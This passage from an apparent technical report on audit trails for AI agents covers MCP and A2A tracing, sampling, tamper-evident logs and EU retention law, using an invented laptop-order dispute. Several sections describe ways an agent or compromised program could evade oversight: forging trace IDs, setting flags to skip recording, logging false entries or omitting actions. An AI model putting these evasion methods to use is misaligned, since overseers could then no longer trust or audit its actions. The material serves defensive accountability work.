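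The old feature will keep working until at least July 2027, but its behaviour has already changed. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server must not send log messages about a request unless the request specifies a log level. If these messages were Company B's only record of the order tool's work, an upgrade could end that record without causing an error.

The third change removes sessions. Under the previous version, a server could issue a session ID, which the client had to send with every later request. Some servers labelled their logs with this ID to group related calls. According to *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), this worked badly because ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one session for as long as they were open and web applications typically started one per page load. An investigator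 who searched by session ID could have found a single call in one case and several unrelated conversations in another.

Losing the session ID should affect few servers. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers that Alexander cites, 90% made no use of the ID in their own code. Servers that do use it can lose it suddenly. *ChatGPT does NOT echo back mcp-session-id anymore* is a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum from someone whose server relied on getting the ID back with each tool call. Even Greptime's example traces from May contain a session attribute that has nothing to record in the new version.

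Alexander suggests grouping log entries by the authenticated caller or by a request identifier. Grouping by caller is too broad for Company B, because it would combine everything the sales agent did that day. The trace ID fits much better, backed by a task ID that the company generates itself. For a while the company will have records both with and without sessions, since AWS's *MCP went stateless* advises keeping the session infrastructure until no older clients remain.

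### Does MCP oblige anyone to keep a record?

*The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe, September 2026), published by the privacy association IAPP, says MCP improves control over which agents may connect to which systems. But the article's main criticism is that MCP "lacks built-in tracing and logging standards", which leaves companies unable to account for what agents did.

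AWS gives nearly the opposite account, describing observability as built into the protocol and stating that every request carries the trace values. The specification requires only that the values follow the W3C formats "when present". A server must reject the JSON request above if the protocol version or the client's capabilities are missing, but the request is still valid without `traceparent`.

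The developer kits don't close this gap. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added spans to the Python kit, but the kit discards them unless the user sets up OpenTelemetry. *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414* only ensures that the Ruby kit passes the trace context values through. Company B could therefore follow every rule in the specification and still have no trace of the laptop order.

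Duraphe's criticism is therefore too broad about tracing, because MCP now has a standard way to pass on an identifier and OpenTelemetry has conventions for what to record about a call. But the criticism is right about accountability, because these rules don't require a sender to include the identifier or a recipient to record it, and MCP's own logging feature, though it still works, is scheduled for removal.

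A stricter specification would help only partly. A test in MCP's conformance suite could check from outside whether a server passes on a trace ID, but not whether the server's owner stored the span or still has it a year later. The company has to require storage and retention through its own rules and its contracts with suppliers.

Company B can enforce the first duty at its gateway by refusing any call without a valid `traceparent`. The July revision puts the method and tool name in the request's headers but leaves the trace values in the body, so the gateway has to open each message to check them. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) adds that the gateway should write its own record, including the trace ID, whenever it refuses a call. Otherwise there may be no record that an agent attempted the call, because it never reaches the tool.

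### Where traces break

The most common failure is probably that a program doesn't pass the values on. If the sales agent's runtime leaves `traceparent` out of its call, the order tool starts a new trace with a new ID. Both halves of the task are then in the store, but nothing connects them. Greptime describes this as normal for MCP systems before the conventions existed, with one trace on the agent's side and another on the server's.

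A company can look for these breaks without waiting for an incident. The order tool should never start a task, so each of its spans should have a parent. If 200 of yesterday's 1,000 order spans have no parent, some caller is dropping the values, and the authenticated identity on those calls should show which one.

Queues cause a similar break. Suppose the order tool places each order in a queue and a warehouse program collects it ten minutes later. The two programs don't call each other directly, so the order tool has to store the trace values in the queued message and the warehouse program has to read them. If the warehouse program takes fifty orders at once, its span can't belong to fifty trees, because a span has only one parent. OpenTelemetry provides span links for this case. A span link is a reference from one span to another, which may be in a different trace. The investigator can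 follow the link from the batch to Maria's order, but only if someone has written the code to create that link.

Long-running tasks are also hard to trace because tracing software normally sends a span only when the operation it records ends. If an order waits all weekend for a manager's approval, the span for the whole task doesn't appear until Monday, and it may never appear if the program crashes on Sunday. Anyone who looks on Saturday will see the finished steps but not the task they belong to.

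MCP's extension for long tasks adds many more calls. The server answers the first request with a handle, and the client then checks repeatedly whether the work is done. A client that checks every ten seconds sends 17,280 requests during a two-day task. Whether these requests join the original trace depends on how developers wrote the client, so the records should also contain the handle. Logging the start of each task as well as its end would show which tasks are still open.

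When a call is retried, the trace may be the only evidence that both calls were attempts at the same thing. Under the July revision, a client whose connection breaks before the answer arrives must send the call again under a new request ID. The two attempts then share only their arguments and, if the client passes it on, the trace ID. If the order tool saved the order and only the reply got lost, the client span shows a failure while the server span shows a success. Tracing helps an investigator find a duplicate order but doesn't prevent one. To prevent duplicates, AWS recommends making tools idempotent, which means that repeating a call has no further effect. The sales agent could send the same purchase number with both attempts, so that the order tool recognises the second as a repeat.

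Some repeated calls are normal. When a tool needs a confirmation, it now returns the result type `input_required`, and the client sends the original call again with the answer. An auditor who counted calls to `create_order` would count a confirmed order twice unless the records included the result type.

Forged identifiers are harder to handle because nothing in `traceparent` proves who wrote it. A compromised program that has seen the trace ID of Maria's order can attach its own calls to her task. It can also invent a new ID for each call, so that its activity looks like many small unrelated tasks, or set the flags to `00` to ask later programs not to record. MCP requests usually include a client name too, but Model Context Protocol warns that senders report it themselves and that nobody should rely on it for security decisions.

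An investigator should therefore use the trace ID to find records and the authenticated identity on each record to decide who acted. Company B can also accept trace values only from its own programs. For a call from anywhere else, the gateway would start a new trace and store the incoming ID as an ordinary attribute. The ID could still help with matching but couldn't change Company B's tree.

### The arithmetic of sampling

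Even when every program passes the values on correctly, most of the trace may be gone by the time anyone looks for it. Traces take up a lot of storage, and engineers usually need only some of them to find out why a system is slow, so many companies keep only a sample.

Suppose that a task passes through four services and that each one keeps 10% of its spans, choosing independently. For the invented company's 20,000 tasks a day, with one span per service:

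- All four spans survive: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one task in 10,000, which is 2 tasks a day
- No span survives: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, which is about 13,122 tasks
- Some but not all survive: 1 − 0.0001 − 0.6561 = 0.3438, which is about 6,876 tasks

Even if each service keeps 90% of its spans, about a third of all tasks have gaps in their traces.

The 6,876 fragments can also mislead an investigator. If the trace of an order has no span for a credit check, the investigator can't tell from the trace whether the agent skipped the check or the sampler discarded the span.

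The sampled flag in `traceparent` exists to prevent this. The first service decides whether to record the whole task and sets the flag to `01` or `00`, and the other services follow it. At a 10% sampling rate, the company then has 2,000 complete traces a day instead of 2. OpenTelemetry's software follows the caller's flag by default, but the benefit disappears if a team gives its own service a separate rate or a central collector drops spans afterwards.

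Coordinated sampling still leaves a 90% chance that Company B has no trace of Maria's order. It also requires choosing whether to keep a trace before anything has happened, when the least information is available. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that software should supply when a span opens because they can affect this choice. For an agent, they are the operation, the model and its supplier, and the server's address and port. They don't include the size of the order, so an order for 40 laptops looks the same as one for 400.

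A company can instead use tail sampling, which means waiting until a task has finished before deciding whether to keep its trace. The collector has to hold every span in the meantime, and a task that waits all weekend for approval will outlast any practical waiting period. The usual rules keep traces with errors or long delays. Maria's order included a timeout, so a rule about errors might have kept its trace, but only by luck, because the wrong quantity caused no error. A rule that keeps the trace of every order above $50,000 would have kept it too, but such rules only work for problems that somebody has anticipated.

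### Why audit events should be exempt

Sampling suits questions about many requests. If a 10% sample of order calls has a median time of two seconds, the other 90% probably does too. But an auditor usually asks about one particular order. If the sample left that order out, even complete traces of other orders can't show who approved it.

Nwodo and Garg describe trace context as "the correlation layer, not the audit trail itself", pointing out that companies typically sample traces and keep them only briefly. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that raw tracing data lacks the durability and verification that governance requires, though several of them work for the company that sells Traccia as the remedy. Nwodo and Garg want every service to write a separate, lasting record of each request that includes the trace ID. Investigators can use the ID to open the trace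 if it still exists. If it doesn't, auditors have to rely on the record, so it needs to include the quantity, the caller, the policy decision and the approval in full.

The cost is a weak objection. If 5% of the invented company's 600,000 daily calls change something, and each audit record takes 2,000 bytes:

- 600,000 × 5% = 30,000 records a day
- 30,000 × 2,000 bytes = 60 megabytes a day, or about 22 gigabytes a year

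Approvals, delegations, refused calls and the replies that a change depended on, such as the stock check before Maria's order, would add to this volume, but even ten times as much would be cheap to store.

Developers have to build the exemption into the software, because an audit record stored only as a span attribute disappears when the sampler drops the span. The order tool should send its audit records by a separate route that ignores the sampled flag, so that a caller can't avoid the audit trail by setting the trace flags to `00`.

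An auditor can check this by comparing counts. If Company B's database shows that agents placed 1,000 orders last week, there should be 1,000 matching audit records. If there are about 100, the records are probably passing through a sampler set to 10%.

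## Protecting the records and keeping them long enough

A separate audit record keeps sampling from discarding the entry that shows 400 laptops, but someone could still alter that entry. The dispute over Maria's order is over $432,000, the price of the 360 extra laptops. If Company B's sales agent changed the number, an administrator there could shift the blame by editing one stored message so that Company A appears to have asked for 400 from the start.

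Tamper-evident logging makes such an edit detectable. It doesn't prevent the edit, and it helps only if somebody later checks the log.

### Storage that accepts only additions

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets programs add records but not change or delete them. Cloud providers sell it under names such as "write once, read many". The company sets a retention period, such as two years, and the storage blocks deletion of a record until the period ends.

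This works only if the people whose actions appear in the log can't change the storage settings. Company B could put the storage in a separate account that its security team runs, out of reach of the sales agent's login and the order system's administrators. An auditor would still have to trust that the storage worked correctly. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* raises this objection to write-only hardware and calls for the logging system to prove its own correct behaviour instead. An auditor also often receives an exported file, which doesn't show what kind of storage it came from.

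### A chain of three records

A hash chain puts the evidence into the records themselves. Each record gets a hash, or fingerprint, that also covers the hash of the record before it:

```
h(i) = H( record(i) + h(i-1) )
```

H is the hash function, and the plus sign means that the program joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value, h(0).

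Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, which is impractical to compute by hand. A toy function can show the mechanism: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the quantity in the record, and keep the last three digits. With a starting value of 1, Company B's log would look like this:

| Record | Quantity | Original hash | Hash if someone changes the first quantity to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Message from Company A | 40 | 47 | 407 |
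| 2. Call to the order tool | 400 | 729 | 249 |
| 3. Confirmation to Company A | 400 | 503 | 143 |

Suppose the administrator changes 40 to 400 in record 1 and leaves everything else alone. An auditor who recomputes the first hash gets 407, but the log contains 47. If the administrator also replaces the 47, the mismatch moves to record 2, because its hash depends on the old value. (The toy function is easy to cheat, since a quantity of 1,040 gives the same hash as 40. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.)

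The administrator can still succeed in two ways. First, they can recompute the whole chain and store 407, 249 and 143. The new chain is consistent, so an auditor can detect the change only by comparing its last hash with an earlier copy of the original, 503. Second, they can delete the newest records, which someone who has just done something wrong will usually want to remove. Without record 3, the log ends at 729 and every remaining hash is correct. Both attacks fail if somebody outside the administrator's control already holds the latest hash and the number of records.

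### Who can use the signing key

A digital signature limits who can rewrite the chain undetected. The logging system uses a private key to compute a signature from the latest hash. The matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not produce a new one. An intruder who can edit the log but can't use the private key could recompute the chain, but couldn't sign its new last hash.

Signing records doesn't prevent tampering by someone who holds the signing key. If Company B's logging system signs its own records, an administrator of that system can rewrite the chain and sign it again, and the new chain will pass every check. Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest on their scale of evidence integrity because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. But the third party still has to trust whoever controlled the key, so an auditor should ask who could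 use it.

Company B can keep the key in a hardware device that never releases it and have a separate team run the device. That helps against a single dishonest administrator. It reassures Company A less, because both teams work for Company B and the device signs whatever an authorised program sends it.

### Proving that one record belongs to a million

An auditor who wants to check one old record against the latest hash of a chain needs all the later records too. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs:

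1. The program hashes each record.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats the second step until one hash, the root, remains.

With four records, the tree looks like this:

```
              root = H(h12 + h34)
             /                   \
     h12 = H(h1 + h2)      h34 = H(h3 + h4)
        /      \              /      \
      h1        h2          h3        h4
```

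To prove that record 1 belongs to the tree, Company B gives the auditor the record and the hashes h2 and h34. The auditor hashes the record to get h1, combines that with h2 to get h12, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If the result matches the root that Company B committed to earlier, the record was in the tree and nobody has changed it since.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. For 1,048,576 records:

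- 1,048,576 = 2²⁰, so the tree has 20 levels above the records
- The proof needs one neighbouring hash per level, or 20 hashes
- A SHA-256 hash has 32 bytes, so the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes

The invented company writes 30,000 audit records a day, so it would reach that number in about 35 days. If the records form a plain chain and each is 2,000 bytes, an auditor checking the oldest record would need about 2.1 gigabytes of later records.

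Crosby and Wallach's version of the tree also lets a logging system prove that today's log continues yesterday's. *Right to History* (2026) reports that their method needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

Company B could also use such a proof to show Company A the record of order 8841 without revealing other customers' orders. It should add a random value to each record before hashing it, because a short record's contents are easy to guess from a plain hash.

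### Publishing a digest outside the company

Once someone outside the company holds a recent root, it is possible to detect whether anyone has rewritten the log, cut off its end or signed it again. The root reveals nothing useful about the records, so Company B can safely send it to its external auditor every hour. An administrator could then tamper undetected with at most the last hour's records, or about 1,250 at a rate of 30,000 a day. This works only if the auditor keeps the roots and somebody compares them with the log.

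An outside copy also exposes an operator who keeps two versions of the log. Company B might show Company A a log whose first message contains 400, and show its own auditor a log whose first message contains 40. Each log would pass its checks, but the two logs would have different roots. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees to detect this kind of discrepancy.

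The company can choose among several places for the root:

| Where the root goes | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|
| A signed message to a customer or auditor | The signing key, and the recipient's copy |
| A timestamping authority | The authority |
| A transparency log | The log's operator |
| A public blockchain | That the blockchain stays available and final |

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) argue in *Agent Flight Recorder* that a public blockchain is worth using only when the disputing parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. They consider hash chains and write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. These limits make their case more believable because their own system uses a blockchain.

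### What Agent Flight Recorder costs

The system is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which rules a program checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent used, the versions of its code, and which agent delegated the work. It leaves out the model's written reasoning.

The prototype converts each record into a standard sequence of bytes before hashing it, so that programs that write the same fields in a different order get the same hash. It then chains the records, builds a Merkle tree from every 100, and combines each tree's root with the previous result to produce a 32-byte hash. Only this hash and a pointer to the previous one go on the blockchain.

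In a table by Bindschaedler and colleagues, plain logging takes 20 microseconds per event and the full system takes 48, so the full system adds about 28. They describe it as adding about 48, which is the total. Either figure is negligible beside a model call that takes seconds. Storage rises from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred takes much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the system closes and signs a batch.

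Publishing the hashes of 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the invented company's 30,000 audit records a day:

- Low-fee network: 0.3 × $2.30 = $0.69 a day, or about $250 a year
- Ethereum itself: 0.3 × $6,885 = about $2,066 a day, or about $754,000 a year

These figures are rough because the paper measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices. Emailing a root to an auditor would cost almost nothing.

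The paper also tested tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect edits or deletions of the last event. Merkle trees detected them in the test, but the 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches of 100, leaving no unfinished batch at the end of the log. In a live system, up to 99 recent events might still be waiting for a tree, and an attacker who controls the machine could remove them. According to the paper, catching such deletions requires a copy of the log on another machine.

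Most of the test data was synthetic. The only real agent data came from five coding tasks with 38 events in total, which the paper used to check speed. The tests show that the method has low overhead and catches these four attacks under the stated assumptions, but they don't measure how often a company would lose keys, let publication lapse or forget to check.

The blockchain also doesn't store the records. If Company B loses the only copy of order 8841's record, the published hash can prove that a record existed but not what it contained.

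### A valid log can be incomplete or false

None of these methods can show that every event reached the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this with a short example. An agent sends the same two approved emails on Monday and Tuesday and logs both each day. On Tuesday it also sends an unapproved email but doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so any check that reads only the log must give the same answer for both days and can't confirm that a person approved every email. Hashes and signatures don't help, because they cover only the entries that exist.

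The log can also contain false entries. If the sales agent's runtime records 40 while sending 400 to the order tool, the chain will preserve the incorrect 40.

Agents make this worse because the runtime usually writes the only record of its own work. *Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark for records of agent runs, found this arrangement in all sixteen frameworks it examined. AI and human readers of the records could often name the fault in a run, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. Zhao also reports, from the same research, that a hash chain over the runtime's own log flagged none of 28 inserted omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the runtime flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the chain's failure follows from how it works.

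This is another reason to compare the runtime's log with a record from a separate system. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The comparison reveals the discrepancy but not its cause, because a person may also have used the account. Zhao advises buyers who are told that a product has "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write.

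Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway inside protected hardware that can prove which program it is running. That would make recording harder to switch off, but actions that bypass the gateway would still leave no entry. Ordinary faults can also cause missing entries. In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could sometimes use a file without the audit log recording the access.

### Recording the decisions around the agent

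Even a protected log of tool calls may not show why the agent was running with a particular model or set of instructions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a system designed to record those reasons.

Their Python library collects technical events, such as the start of training, a test result, a deployment or a changed setting. A command-line tool lets people add approvals, statements that a requirement has been met, and "risk waivers" (permissions to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose). The entry for each human decision includes the person responsible, the reason and the systems it covers. Everything goes into one text file with a SHA-256 hash chain, and a checking program reports the first record that doesn't match.

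For the laptop order, such a trail could show who approved version 41 of the sales agent's instructions and whether anyone had tested that version with large orders. The design gives auditors less detail about a single action than Agent Flight Recorder does, so the two systems complement each other.

Bindschaedler and colleagues found that a plain hash chain misses the removal of the last event. Ojewale and colleagues therefore overstate what such a chain can do when they write that replaying it can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. They mention signatures and external timestamps as stronger options, but the checker they describe only replays the chain. They also call the overhead modest without measuring it, and their library doesn't encrypt the file. They do stress that a sequence of events doesn't establish that one caused another.

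### What the EU AI Act requires

The law requires much less than these systems provide. The three articles of the EU AI Act that deal directly with logs apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Other systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, that fall under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

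An agent that buys laptops probably falls outside both groups. An agent that ranks job applicants probably falls inside the first. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), imposes these duties:

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
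| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, meaning the company that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |

The six-month period applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

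Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose, such as ranking applicants, takes on the provider's duties even if it did not build the model.

Article 12 states what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, but lists minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems. A company's system could therefore record events and still omit the field needed to settle a dispute. The article also does not require hash chains or signatures.

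These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to Zhao, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft as of September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval.

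These rules apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that installed a hiring agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid the logging duties until it changed the design significantly. Relying on this would be risky, because agents change often and a new model might count as a significant change.

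Six months is also too short for many audits. If a company deletes its logs after six months and audits its agents every December, the records from January to May will be gone. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, so an auditor in the third year might be able to read how an agent was supposed to work but not what it did.

### Rules for brokers and US agencies

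Financial firms often have to keep records much longer. Under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, US brokers must keep many business records for three or six years. Since a 2022 amendment, they can store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system that logs every change and deletion and can recreate the original. The rule doesn't automatically cover an agent's messages, but a broker can't avoid the rule by letting an agent write a message or place an order that would otherwise be covered.

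For US federal agencies, the usual reference is NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many private companies also use. Its audit controls set no general number of years. The most relevant ones are:

| Control | What it requires | Application to the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| AU-3 | Records of what happened, when, where, from what source, with what result and who was involved | Company B should add the quantity, which the basic list doesn't name |
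| AU-5 | A response when logging fails | Someone gets an alert if the order tool's records stop arriving |
| AU-9 | Protection of logs against unauthorised access, change and deletion | Stronger versions include write-once media, separate systems and approval by two people |
| AU-10 | Evidence that stops someone from falsely denying an action | The sales agent signs its own step |
| AU-11 | Retention for a period that the organisation chooses | Company B has to choose a period and justify it |

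A draft identity standard for agents at the IETF also leaves out the quantity. Zhao points out that the draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but that its seven minimum fields include the requested action and not its arguments, such as an email's recipient.

### When the log becomes a record of employees

Long retention conflicts with privacy law, because an agent's logs also record the activity of the people who use it. Maria's requests may reveal when she works, what mistakes she makes and, if she orders an adapted keyboard, something about her health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. The possibility of a future investigation is a weak justification for keeping every conversation for ten years.

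Keeping full conversations in a separate store reduces the conflict, because the company can delete them sooner than the audit records. Ojewale and colleagues recommend favoring data about an exchange over its full text, and removing sensitive details consistently. This filtering has to happen before the program writes the record, because anything missed can't be deleted from an append-only store.

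To find out whether managers approve requests without reading them, a company might measure how long each manager takes. The company could also use these figures to rank managers by speed, and managers who knew that might approve requests even faster. The company can reduce this risk by reporting approval times per team, examining individual managers' times only after an incident, and telling employees about both practices in advance.

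The law may also require notice or agreement. Once Article 26(7) of the AI Act applies, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. In Germany, a works council generally has to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

Ojewale and colleagues warn that having logs should not justify surveillance of workers, and want the company to record who reads them. This access log needs the same protection as the others, since an administrator who can erase it can look up a colleague without leaving a trace.

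### Deleting a name without breaking the chain

Suppose Maria leaves Company A and asks it to erase her data. The GDPR gives her a right to erasure, with exceptions that include data the company needs for legal claims or must keep by law. Company A could probably refuse while it is disputing the order. Once no exception applies, it has to remove her data from the log, even though the log is designed to reveal any removal.

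If her name is inside a chained record, deleting it changes that record's hash and makes the log look tampered with. The solution is to keep personal data outside the chain from the beginning:

1. Company A stores Maria's name and messages in a separate encrypted file.
2. It puts a hash of the encrypted file in the chained record, along with the quantity and other business fields.
3. When the retention period ends, it deletes the file or destroys the key that decrypts it.
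4. The chained record stays unchanged, so the log still verifies.

After that, an auditor can still check that the order was for 400 laptops but can't read who requested it. Company A should therefore keep the name and the quantity in different places. If both were in the encrypted file, erasing Maria's name would also erase the evidence about the order.

Destroying the key to an encrypted file also makes its backup copies unreadable, but only if nobody can recreate the key. In Agent Flight Recorder, each event's key is computed from a key for its batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that deleting the event's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can compute it again. Their formula derives the batch key from a master secret, so the company would also have to prevent anyone from recomputing the batch key from that secret, without losing access to everyone else's records.

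A separate random key for each record would be simpler to erase. At 30,000 records a day and 32 bytes per key, the keys would take up less than one megabyte a day. But the company would have to protect and back up a large table of keys, and remove deleted keys from the backups.

It is less clear whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person. A record of an order from Company A's Leeds office at 13:58 might identify Maria if she was the only person working there. A company should get legal advice before it builds the log, because it can't easily change years of chained records afterwards.

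### What the model provider keeps

A company that loses its own record of a conversation may be unable to recover it from the model provider, which may keep its copy only briefly. In 2025, for example, OpenAI by default kept the inputs and outputs of business API calls for up to 30 days, and approved customers could arrange for no retention. Retention periods change and can differ between products, so a company should check its current contract.

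A 30-day retention period is about one sixth of the AI Act's six-month minimum and is short compared with the time companies take to discover incidents. Services Australia learned of an agent's access to its files after twelve weeks. A record of that access kept for 30 days would have been deleted almost eight weeks earlier.

The company must meet its own duties even if the provider deletes its logs on schedule. Article 26(6) covers logs under the deployer's control, which would include those its own runtime writes. If the company kept no logs itself and relied on the provider's copy, it may have nothing to give an auditor. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. The company could use that agreement to settle access to logs.

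It is often better for a company to record traffic at a gateway between the runtime and the model, and have the provider keep as little as possible, than to ask the provider to keep everything for years. The company then has an independent record and controls how long it lasts, and no other company holds years of its employees' conversations. *Hearsay* used a similar record to find what a runtime's own record had left out or added.

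Company A's retention schedule might look like this:

| Records | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 30 days | Engineers mostly use them for recent faults |
| Encrypted conversations | 15 months | Covers a yearly audit plus three months to carry it out |
| List linking pseudonyms to employees | 3 years | Limits how long the log can identify people |
| Audit records of orders and approvals | 7 years | Outlasts the six years that English law usually allows for contract claims |
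| Past versions of rules, instructions and the agent register | 7 years | Auditors need them to interpret the audit records |
| Published roots, public keys and record formats | 7 years | Auditors need them to check the hashes and signatures |

These periods are examples, and a bank or a hospital would need different ones. Automatic deletion also has to stop when a dispute begins. If Company A rejects the invoice for 400 laptops in March and nobody suspends deletion, the conversation that could show where the number changed will disappear the following year, quite possibly before a court asks for it.

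## Following a task into another company

Company A's retention schedule covers only its own records. If Company A rejects the invoice for 400 laptops, those records show what its purchasing agent sent to Company B and what came back. Company B holds the records of the steps in between, and it stands to lose the sale if those records show that its agent made the mistake.

### Why the trail stops at the boundary

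A2A protects both sides by limiting what one agent can see of another. Company B can replace its stock system without asking its customers, and a hijacked purchasing agent can't access Company B's database.

Both companies also have reasons to keep their logs private. The sales agent's instructions may contain the lowest price Company B will accept, and its input may include other customers' orders. Company A's log contains the purchasing agent's $50,000 limit, which would help a seller decide what price to quote. Either log might hold personal data that privacy law restricts, or evidence of the company's own mistake.

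The two companies share some records. An A2A task has an ID, a context ID that groups related tasks, the messages exchanged and a current state. Company A can ask Company B's agent for the task and its recent history, but it gets Company B's copy, which may not last. Ghumare warns that the default task store keeps tasks in memory, so they disappear when the program restarts. Company A should therefore save its own copy of each message when it sends or receives it.

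### What A2A version 1.0 requires

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses "must" for duties, "should" for recommendations that a developer can set aside for a good reason, and "may" for options. These are the provisions that matter most for an audit:

| Provision | Force |
|---|---|
| Authenticate every incoming request | Must |
| Show a caller only the tasks it has permission to see | Must |
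| Keep credentials and personal data out of logs, unless they are necessary there and properly protected | Must |
| Log events such as failed logins, refused permissions and suspicious requests | Should |
| Provide audit trails for sensitive operations | Should |
| Verify at least one signature before trusting an agent card | Should |
| Sign agent cards | May |

The specification's only strict rule about logs limits what they may contain. It recommends an audit trail but doesn't list the fields to record, set a retention period or require one company to show its trail to another. Company B could follow every recommendation and still not record the quantity.

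The project covers tracing in its separate guidance for enterprises. The June 2025 text, which predates version 1.0, recommends that both sides take part in distributed tracing and pass `traceparent` in the HTTP headers. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a later copy, keeps that advice and recommends that both sides log the task ID and trace context. In *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) call MCP and A2A "scaffolds, not foundations", because the protocols don't by themselves define what a delegation means or supply evidence of compliance. That seems fair for the laptop order, where A2A delivers the message and the companies decide what to prove about it.

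Signed agent cards deal with the separate risk that the purchasing agent sends its order to an impostor. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which somebody copies a trusted card and changes only the address. If Company B signs its card, Company A's signature check will fail on a copy with a changed address.

Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) presents signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare rightly cautions that a signature protects the card's integrity but doesn't show whether the organisation behind the key is one the company wants to deal with. A card's signature may include the web address of the key that verifies it, so an impostor could sign a false card and point to its own key. Company A can avoid this by getting Company B's key when they sign the supply contract and accepting no other. It should also keep a copy of the card with each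 order, since Company B may change the card later.

Version 1.0 also has a standard way for an agent to request approval before it acts. Company B's agent can move the task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explain what approval it needs. The purchasing agent can answer, refuse, or put its own task into the same state and pass the request to Maria. A request to approve 400 laptops for $480,000 would then appear in both companies' task histories. The approval normally travels by a separate secure channel, and according to the specification, the client may not be notified when the other agent receives it and resumes work. Both companies should therefore log the approval under the task ID, because the histories will otherwise contain the request but not the approval.

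### One agent's steps inside another's

A2A lets developers add features through extensions, which an agent lists on its card. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for traceability. An agent that supports it produces a `ResponseTrace`, a list of the steps it took. Each step is a call to a tool (`ToolInvocation`) or to another agent (`AgentInvocation`). If the other agent also supports the extension, its trace can go inside the step that called it.

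For the laptop order, with arguments included, the result might look like this:

```
purchasing-agent
├── ToolInvocation: finance reservation     $48,000
└── AgentInvocation: sales-agent            quantity 40
    ├── ToolInvocation: check_stock         LT-14
    ├── ToolInvocation: create_order        quantity 400, timed out
    └── ToolInvocation: create_order        quantity 400, succeeded
```

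Company A could see at once that 40 crossed the boundary and 400 reached the order tool, but only if Company B had chosen to support the extension and reveal those steps. Company B's software writes the inner part of the trace, so it could leave out a step or report a false quantity. Stephens and colleagues present the extension as a way to diagnose problems between cooperating agents, and it suits that purpose better than resolving a dispute over money.

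A2A extensions with the same name can do different things. Aion publishes another extension called Traceability, which sends trace IDs to the other agent and tells it not to return any trace data. The parties are supposed to find each other's records in a shared logging system. A contract that required only "the traceability extension" could leave Company A unable to see Company B's steps, so the contract should give the extension's full web identifier.

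### Four ways to join the records

The companies could agree on any of these arrangements:

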